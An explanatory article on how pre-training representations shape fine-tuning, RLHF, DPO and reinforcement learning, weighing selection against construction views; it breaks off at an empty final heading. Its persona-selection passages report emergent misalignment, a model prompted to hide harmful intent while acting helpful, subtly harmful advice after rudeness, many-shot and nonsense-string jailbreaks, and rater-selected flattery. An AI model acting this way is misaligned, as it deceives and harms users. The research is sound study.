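# How pre-training representations affect the efficiency and outcome of fine-tuning and preference training

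## How language models are trained in stages, and what a representation is

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, they adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast body of documents. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, declines some requests and works through problems step by step. Researchers disagree about how much of the finished system was already present after pre-training. One view, which includes the superficial alignment hypothesis and the persona selection model, is that pre-training supplies the concepts and post-training selects among them. Rival views are that post-training builds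 abilities that were missing, or that pre-training helps only because it leaves the weights easy to train further.

### The stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Pre-training compares that output with the token that follows in the document and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The model produces text by predicting one token at a time.

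At this point the model is a base model, which continues text whether or not the continuation is useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by one of the developers of the Tülu models, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, made by post-training the same base model, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops. The base model could already recall the fact, and post-training changed the form of the answer. But recalling a president is easy, so this example doesn't show whether harder skills are also present before post-training.

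Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The data are prompts paired with examples of the desired response, and the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the same as in pre-training. For a prompt x and a demonstration y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to a token. The signal therefore reaches the weights token by token. Each token of the demonstration becomes more probable in its place, and no example marks a response as one to avoid.

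Preference training does supply that negative signal. Its data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r. The standard formula turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

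P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of two points thus corresponds to an 88% chance of winning the comparison. The model in training then writes its own responses, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Some of the resemblance between a model before and after RLHF therefore comes from this penalty, so not all of it is evidence that the earlier model already had what was needed.

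Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, its loss is −log σ(β[Δ(A) − Δ(B)]). Here Δ(y) is the logarithm of the ratio between the current probability of a response y and its probability when DPO began, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training lowers the loss by increasing Δ(A) − Δ(B).

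What a model gains from a text depends heavily on which of these losses developers apply to it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found this in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with fully public training data. After their model had been through SFT, more SFT on reasoning written by a strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They then paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from a far weaker model and trained on the contrast with DPO. The smaller of their two reasoning models improved from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

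Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. For example, the model might be asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its working and a final answer, and the program returns 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training samples several responses per problem, makes the correct ones more probable, and may return to the same problems hundreds of times. If the responses to a problem are all right or all wrong, comparing them doesn't show how to change the weights. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This form of RLVR needs a model that already solves some problems at least sometimes.

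The Olmo 3 report gives the size of each stage for one real system, leaving aside a short stage on long documents.

| Stage | Data | What the signal attaches to | Amount for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text, academic papers and other documents | Each next token | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected mathematics, code and question-answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning | Each next token | 100 billion tokens |
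| SFT | Prompts with full responses | Each token of the response | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse responses | The gap between two responses | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a checking program or a judging model | Each response as a whole | About 100,000 prompts |

The token count in the first row is modest by current standards. Lambert gives the usual range as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training. The second row matters more for what follows because Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, and the resulting model is still considered a base model. An ability found in a recent base model therefore did not necessarily come from web text.

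Post-training is not always a small part of training, so arguments that assume it is are weaker now than they were in 2023. According to Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning took about 5% of the computing time for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR popular. The later Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 200 processors, which is more than a tenth of the processor-hours used for its pre-training.

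### What a representation is

At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. One can treat each list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A representation is a pattern in these activations that the model uses to encode something, such as a city, a grammatical tense or a character trait.

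The trait "Evil", a disposition to harm or manipulate people, makes a convenient example. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, a model that expresses the trait recommends taking the cash and returning the wallet empty. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for this trait inside the Olmo 3 base model. Since a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex, malicious in one set of prompts and harmless in the other, and let the model continue stories about what Alex would do. Twenty situations in five phrasings gave 100 continuations for the trait. A second language model scored each continuation for the intended character and for coherence, and the researchers discarded the failures. They then averaged the activations at one layer over each set and subtracted:

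v = (average activation, malicious Alex) − (average activation, harmless Alex).

The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets share, such as the wallet, the grammar and the name. The result, v, is a direction in activation space, and the further a new activation lies along it, the more it resembles those from the malicious continuations. The subtraction cannot separate things that always vary together, so if malicious Alex is also consistently rude, v will contain some rudeness.

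*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, finds good support for the claim that models encode some concepts along straight lines, or directions, in their representation space, and substantial evidence that they do not encode all concepts this way. Some concepts lie on curved surfaces or spread across several interacting parts of the space. A failed search for a direction is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

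### What the tools show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect activations from, say, past-tense and present-tense sentences, fit a direction that separates the two groups, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that information about tense is present in the activations and easy to read off, but not that the model uses that information.

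*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a network can encode information that does not help with its task. The researchers trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. The networks had started from word vectors learned earlier from other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, using the full training set, accuracy for that design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Most of the information about tense had come from the earlier training and remained after training on the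 task. These networks are much smaller and older in design than modern language models, but the distinction between encoding information and using it does not depend on size.

Philosophers have tried to include use in the definition of a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a representation carry information the system can use, and proposes probes as a simple test. Ravichander and colleagues' result shows how large the gap can be between the information a system could use and the information it does use.

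Steering tests whether a direction influences a model's behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is writing, and check whether the text changes as predicted. In the running example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues add v, scaled to a fixed fraction of the typical size of the activations, and score how much more "Evil" the output becomes. If the trait appears when they add v, the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, which a probe cannot establish. However, Barez and colleagues warn that adding one direction may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found with one set of prompts may fail on another. Researchers can also erase a direction to see what changes, but if nothing does, the result is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

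Probes and steering require researchers to choose a concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations alone. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Its training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for each active direction. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate a given direction and try to name it. They use these directions instead of single neurons because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, probably as a result of models representing more features than they have dimensions.

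Sparse autoencoders and related methods can be used to look for what fine-tuning has added, by comparing the dictionaries of features they learn before and after. According to the survey, however, a feature can appear new when fine-tuning has only rotated the direction that represents it, and a feature that seems absent from the base model may be present in another form. A claim that a feature exists only after fine-tuning therefore needs further tests before it counts against the view that post-training selects from what the base model already contains.

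Another tool, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes the model instead of reading its activations. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices that are added to them. Researchers choose the size of these matrices, so they can also use LoRA to measure how small a change is enough to produce a given behaviour.

### Three questions that can have different answers

The question of whether post-training draws on concepts from pre-training combines several questions. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence on one of them as evidence on another.

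Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders can all give evidence about whether the base model contains a concept. Steering gives the strongest evidence because it shows an effect on behaviour.

A base model that already represents a concept may need fewer examples, fewer training steps or changes to fewer weights in later training. Testing this requires comparing base models that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Finding the concept in a model does not show that it helps, because fine-tuning might not use it. The networks that Ravichander and colleagues studied, for example, carried information about tense that was useless for their task. Efficient fine-tuning does not show this either, because pre-training might leave weights that adapt quickly to almost anything, including rules the corpus never contained.

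Later training may not pick out the concept its designers intended. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone. The examples fit both the rule "refuse to help people hurt others" and the rule "refuse questions about chemicals". Even if the base model contains both concepts and a few hundred examples are plenty to change its behaviour, the model may still learn the second rule and refuse to explain how to store bleach.

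## The view that pre-training supplies the concepts and later training selects among them

The best-known early statement of this view is about knowledge and skills. A more recent one is about character, and either could be true without the other.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pre-training. In this view, alignment, meaning the training that turns a base model into an assistant, only teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. For example, on the web the question "How do I descale a kettle?" might come before a clear answer, a joke, an advertisement or a list of similar questions, and a base model gives some probability to each. According to the hypothesis, alignment makes the clear answer more probable, while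 the facts about vinegar and limescale come from pre-training.

If post-training mostly teaches style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues drew this conclusion and reported good results from 1,000 examples.

They did not define knowledge, capabilities or formats, which left their claim open to dispute. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting criticism, from Lambert among others. The critics argued that if a model already has a capability, its performance should level off after very little further training, but that on many tasks it does not.

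Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed words with a quantity. Take a task T, such as grade-school mathematics problems, and a target score δ, such as 90%. The complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. Now let the program use the weights θ of a pre-trained model without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ.

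The hypothesis is then that many practical tasks need a long program without θ but only a short one with it. The program may contain fine-tuning examples, a few altered weights or a prompt, so we can use program length to compare several kinds of evidence. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

This version is clearer but weaker than the original. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that it sets no threshold for "short". A short program can also contain new information. For example, the rules of a card game can fit in a paragraph, so teaching them to a model would count as superficial even if no document in the corpus described the game.

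### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, apply the idea of selection to character. They credit earlier writers with the idea. They argue that the next words in a document depend on who is writing and on what the people in it want. Inferring these things from the opening makes the rest easier to predict, so pre-training favours weights that let a model do this. One of their examples is a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for any character that a model can simulate like this, including real people,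 fictional characters and AI systems.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Given a transcript in which a user asks an "Assistant" questions, it writes the Assistant's next line much as it would write any other character's. Marks and colleagues think the model still does this after post-training, which gives the Assistant a more definite personality.

The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats training as the updating of probabilities. Pre-training leaves a distribution over what the Assistant might be like: helpful, say, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt x with a response y, is then evidence about which it is. In symbols this is Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

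P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona).

Training on a response y raises the probability of personas that would probably have given it and lowers the probability of the others. Because the result is still a distribution over personas, the conversation can narrow it further. A prompt with a great many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can make the model comply too, because the examples are overwhelming evidence for an Assistant that complies.

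*Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this to preference training. A rater who picks the better of two responses also picks, usually without intending to, the sort of character who would give it. Raters who judge replies one at a time may favour agreeable ones, and so select a flatterer, even if over the long run they would want an assistant that tells them when they are wrong.

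Marks and colleagues argue that post-training adapts an existing character because this is simpler than building a new one. Pre-training has already taught the model to simulate people with all kinds of goals, and nearly all post-training data consist of dialogues in which a knowledgeable, helpful person could have spoken the Assistant's lines. They also expect deep learning to reuse existing mechanisms, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. This is plausible, but they present it as a likely tendency and do not demonstrate it. They add that the argument might weaken if developers trained models on tasks far from anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly.

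The most striking evidence for this view comes from fine-tuning that generalises in unexpected ways. Researchers who trained a model to slip security flaws into code found that it began to express a desire to harm people, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the US had 38 states. These results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, because unrequested sabotage suggests a malicious speaker, while insecure code written on request suggests only an obedient one.

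In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite results just as well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless and few are malicious. If, say, 990 out of 1,000 are careless, Bayes's rule favours carelessness, and a model that stayed harmless would also have looked like a success for the theory. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked egregious, not accidental, and that nobody could have presented the opposite result on bird names as a success. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. The argument about code depends on how probable malice is given code like this, which researchers could try to measure in a base model before fine-tuning it.

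Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, comes closer to the kind of prediction the commenter wanted. If a post-trained model's characters come from pre-training, the base model should recognise them. Amram told a post-trained Olmo 3 model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and so should act helpfully. Amram then collected its answers to everyday moral dilemmas and removed any that looked suspicious. The Olmo 3 base model scored each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The difference in log probability, summed over a set of 30 answers, was higher for the secretly harmful model than for the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing when asked directly which instructions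 had produced the answers.

This is good evidence that the two models share a set of characters. It is weaker evidence about what post-training selects, because the harmful character came from a prompt and the base model was given a description worded much like that prompt. The method also failed to distinguish secretly harmful models from secretly friendly ones when the models wrote only strings of numbers.

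*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents results that fit the theory less well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character begins to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite.

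A story the Assistant writes about other people is not, strictly speaking, evidence about the Assistant. The researchers also transferred arbitrary quirks, such as talking about bees after hearing the word "don't", which are unlikely to belong to any persona in the pre-training text. Yet the Assistant took up quirks more often from characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones, which suggests that the model represents the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways. The findings therefore count against the Bayesian account of training more than against the broader idea that the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training.

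### How much the persona explains

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues explicitly allow that post-training can teach new capabilities. For example, no character in the pre-training text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it. In this respect the theory differs from Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis. If reinforcement learning taught a model a completely new way to play chess, that would be a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but not for the theory of Marks and colleagues as long as the player was still recognisably a character.

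Under this theory, the Assistant can also vary between conversations, and the model can stop playing the Assistant. When a user sent only the literal text "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently continuing a program in which that text might have appeared.

Finally, Marks and colleagues allow that the model may simulate a character poorly, and they use this to explain what they call complicating evidence. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered no, and then apologised and answered yes. Certain meaningless strings of characters can make a model comply with harmful requests. People do not normally behave like this. Marks and colleagues compare such failures to a line in a novel in which someone claims that water boils at 50°C. The novelist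 may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but the speaker is still a character in both cases. The line would count against the theory only if it served some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers.

This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but it could also explain away almost any inhuman behaviour. The theory therefore needs an independent way to tell when a model lacks the skill to play its character.

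The authors say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. One possibility, which they call the operating system view, is that the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the opposite extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask, an idea people often illustrate with a tentacled monster called a shoggoth. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple mechanism for switching between personas. This mechanism might keep switching until the user seems engaged, even though no persona aims at engagement.

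One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest form of the simulator view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even in the user's part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but a network with preferences of its own could produce the same result.

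*The persona selection model*, a shorter summary from Anthropic, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less like personas. Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they describe this as an impression and give no measurements.

### A formula for selection

For one common kind of post-training, selection has an exact mathematical meaning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training of this kind maximises

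J(π) = (average of r(x)) − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here x is a complete response to a given prompt, and r(x) is its reward. The starting model gives the response probability π₀(x), and the model in training gives it π(x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive constant β sets the price of diverging. The best possible model is then

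π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes only a few lines, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows. Rearranging the definition of π* gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J makes π₀ cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the maximizer.

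Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as another case of Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation depends on the penalty, because without it the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however unlikely that response was under the starting model.

With the penalty, a response that starts at probability zero stays there, because exp(r(x)/β) is finite and zero times any finite number is zero. Giving the response any probability would make the penalty infinite. But language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question is what happens to very rare responses.

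Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The starting model usually replies evasively and sometimes honestly. Once in 100,000 times, it gives an excellent reply that finds the flaw and shows how to fix it.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Best model, β = 1 | Best model, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.80 | 0 | 36% | 0.1% |
| Honest | 0.19 | 2 | 63% | 86% |
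| Rare, excellent | 0.00001 | 4 | 0.025% | 13.5% |
| Other | 0.00999 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

At β = 1, the honest reply has a weight of 0.19 × e², or about 1.40, and the evasive reply keeps its weight of 0.80. The weights add up to about 2.21, so the honest reply's probability is 1.40/2.21, or 63%. The excellent reply has the highest reward, but its initial probability is so small that multiplying it by e⁴, about 55, raises it to only about 1 in 4,000. Reducing β to 0.25 has the same effect as multiplying every reward by four. The factor for the excellent reply becomes e¹⁶, almost nine million, and its probability rises to 13.5%. At β = 0.1 it would exceed 99.9%.

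Selection can therefore change behaviour greatly, so a large change after post-training is not in itself evidence against the selection view. A model that dodged the question four times out of five now almost never does, although the starting model could already have produced every reply it gives.

The formula describes the best solution, which a real training run may not find. If training samples a few dozen responses to a prompt, a response with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring will almost certainly not be among them, so the reward cannot reinforce it directly. The starting model has also usually been through SFT, so π₀ is not strictly the base model. Explicit penalties may matter less than the mathematics suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), they often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

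Because π₀ and π* are only probabilities of text, even a perfect match to the formula would not show how the network produces them. Training could reach π* by strengthening a representation of honesty learned in pre-training, or by building a new mechanism with the same effect on the output. The formula therefore supports the view that later training selects among responses, but showing that it selects among concepts requires evidence from the model's activations.

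### What the view predicts

If the selection view is right, post-training should be easier when the base model already gives the desired behaviour a reasonable probability. Behaviour that is foreign to the corpus should need more examples, more changes to the weights or a longer program. The penalty is one measure of this difficulty. Moving all the probability to a single reply gives a divergence of log(1/π₀(x)), which is 1.7 for the honest reply above and 11.5 for the excellent one. Marks and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. One group found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, while another found that small models seem to learn from scratch how to solve hard chess puzzles.

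If this view is right, post-training should mostly change when existing features activate and how strongly, and should add few new ones. A feature that responds to a panicking character in a story should also respond when the Assistant is in a similar position. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may be biased, because features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, and researchers would then find them more often.

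The view also implies that the same post-training should produce different assistants from base models whose training texts contain different characters and values, and that concepts missing from those texts should be hard to select. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has used similar reasoning to argue that a good enough predictor may already contain a usable concept of human values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers wrote values into the pre-training data as articles of a constitution. They removed every example that cited certain articles from the fine-tuning data, but the finished chat model still cited those articles. A model without the special pre-training never did. The remaining fine-tuning examples presumably taught the model to cite articles, but it could have learned of the missing ones only in pre-training.

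## The rival views, and what would count against each

The selection view has two main rivals. The construction view is that post-training builds abilities the base model lacked. The starting-point view is that pre-training helps by leaving weights that are easy to train further, whatever the corpus was about. The conditional view is a compromise, in which the right account depends on the base model. Supporters of these views disagree partly because they often measure different things.

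### The construction view

The main argument for this view is that reinforcement learning can combine old skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions on strings. One function might reverse a string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying them in that order turns "cat" into "tacc". They then used reinforcement learning on problems that required combining functions. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including longer chains. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

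In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model had to practise combining functions to learn to do it. Reinforcement learning on single functions improved only those functions. *OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict their findings. It reports that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both, although their accuracy on each skill alone was often above 69%. This may be because training had never rewarded them for combining the two. *OMEGA* also reports that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a different kind of strategy, which is harder to reconcile with the construction view.

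Another weakness of experiments on ordinary language models is that nobody knows exactly what the pre-training text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this by training a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. Each rule replaces a string with a single letter, such as "dff" with "b", and the pre-training text applied one rule at a time, forwards or backwards. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit.

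The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could rewrite "bae" as "a" in one step. Such merged steps never appeared in the pre-training text. They overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients the base model provides.

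Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar effect when simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it correctly applied one shortcut in 7 of 9 test circuits, although no demonstration contained that shortcut and no training problem required it.

Supporters also point to how much post-training models can benefit from. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Models may also keep improving during long reinforcement learning runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that after training had apparently levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking. It concludes that short runs mainly draw out latent ability and that sustained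 ones can add modest improvements in reasoning.

The construction view would be wrong about a given training run if the base model could already produce the solutions. In the same study, reinforcement learning corrected a model's answers to 29 grade-school mathematics problems, but the base model could already solve all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

### The starting-point view

If pre-training mainly supplied concepts, pre-training on meaningless text should help little. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, pre-trained a model on random three-letter strings and still got much of the usual benefit on some summarisation tasks. They suggest that pre-training may largely provide "better initialization from an optimization perspective", meaning weights from which further training works well.

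Another version of the view holds that pre-training teaches general-purpose computation. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the layers that do nearly all the processing in GPT-2, a language model. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other small sets of weights, less than 0.1% of the total. The frozen layers had learned only from text, but they helped with images and proteins. On CIFAR-10, a test of recognising objects in small photographs, accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 61.7% when the frozen layers were random. On a protein classification task with over a thousand possible labels, the figures were 12.7% and 9.3%. Lu and colleagues argue that the layers had learned ways of processing sequences that work for many kinds of data. But the random layers also did surprisingly well, so the transformer design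 accounts for much of the performance, rather than pre-training.

If pre-training only gave the weights a convenient scale, their exact arrangement would not matter. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), using models that had first learned from abstract data such as balanced brackets. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. This favours the version based on computation.

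In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), Fittschen, Messner and colleagues trained a model on natural language, reset the parts that handle its vocabulary, and trained it again. The first round of training gave it a large early advantage. A small hand-built circuit, with no information about any language, gave a new model the same advantage. But the advantage faded with longer training. The reset had also discarded much of what the model knew about particular words, so the experiment could not measure how much that knowledge would have helped. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that natural language does at least as well as synthetic data for the same amount of computing.

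The starting-point view can explain why later training is fast, but it explains little about what a model learns from that training. For example, an all-purpose circuit does not explain why a model trained on archaic bird names then gave nineteenth-century answers. It would count against the view if removing one concept from the pre-training corpus made that concept harder to teach later but left others as easy to teach as before.

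### The conditional view

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, calls the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities "ill-posed" in the abstract. Qu would first ask how often the base model already produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each step when told which step to take. Qu proposes that reinforcement learning amplifies solutions that already appear, may be able to combine steps the model has mastered, and struggles when the model can't perform the steps.

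There is good evidence that the starting model matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but did little for pass@32. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to construct new abilities in the first case and select among existing ones in the second.

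Abdulsalam and colleagues found a comparable effect by changing the pre-training text. String-shortening steps were about equally common in the text for two of their base models, but in one model's text more of the steps came in unbroken runs. Only that model developed merged steps as expected under the same reinforcement learning. The experiments support the construction view and also show that what reinforcement learning builds depends on pre-training.

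Nobody doubts that results depend on the starting point, so the conditional view is interesting only if measurements of the base model can predict what training will do. Qu acknowledges that there is no principled way yet to set the thresholds between cases, and that testing the individual steps has not been shown to improve on predictions from the success rate alone. The conditional view would fail if base models with the same measurements responded very differently to the same training. It concerns tasks with checkable answers, and it is unclear what the "steps" would be for a trait such as honesty.

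### Three meanings of "new"

A "new" ability may be an output the base model would not have produced, a combination of skills it already had, or an internal feature it lacked. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

New outputs are the easiest to look for, but average scores can hide them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the overall pass@256 did not show the gain.

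A new output does not require a new skill. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024.

If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each of the five steps to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵, or about one in six, without the model having learned any new kind of step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this example to argue that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities on whole problems by improving a model's success on single steps. They treat a model as lacking a capability if it never succeeds in a large number of samples, such as 128.

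That definition makes the answer depend on how many times researchers sample the base model, so two laboratories could disagree about whether the same ability is new. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.0024, that chance is 26% for 128 attempts and 91% for 1,000.

Researchers also give different names to similar changes. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way, then applied reinforcement learning with longer puzzles. Models taught one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy. Those taught both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared. The models also became better at carrying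 out long chains of steps, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify as improving an existing strategy. Yuan and colleagues would call learning to chain steps a new skill. Some of this disagreement is about words, although the two sets of experiments also differ in what the models had been trained on beforehand.

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the regions of activation space that various concepts occupied while a model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. A few regions became tighter at particular layers, and most barely changed. This fits the selection view, but the study tracked only concepts chosen in advance, so it could not have detected a new internal feature outside that list. The merged steps in the invented grammar are new combinations in the model's output, but it remains unknown whether a new internal feature produces them.

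### When everything counts as latent

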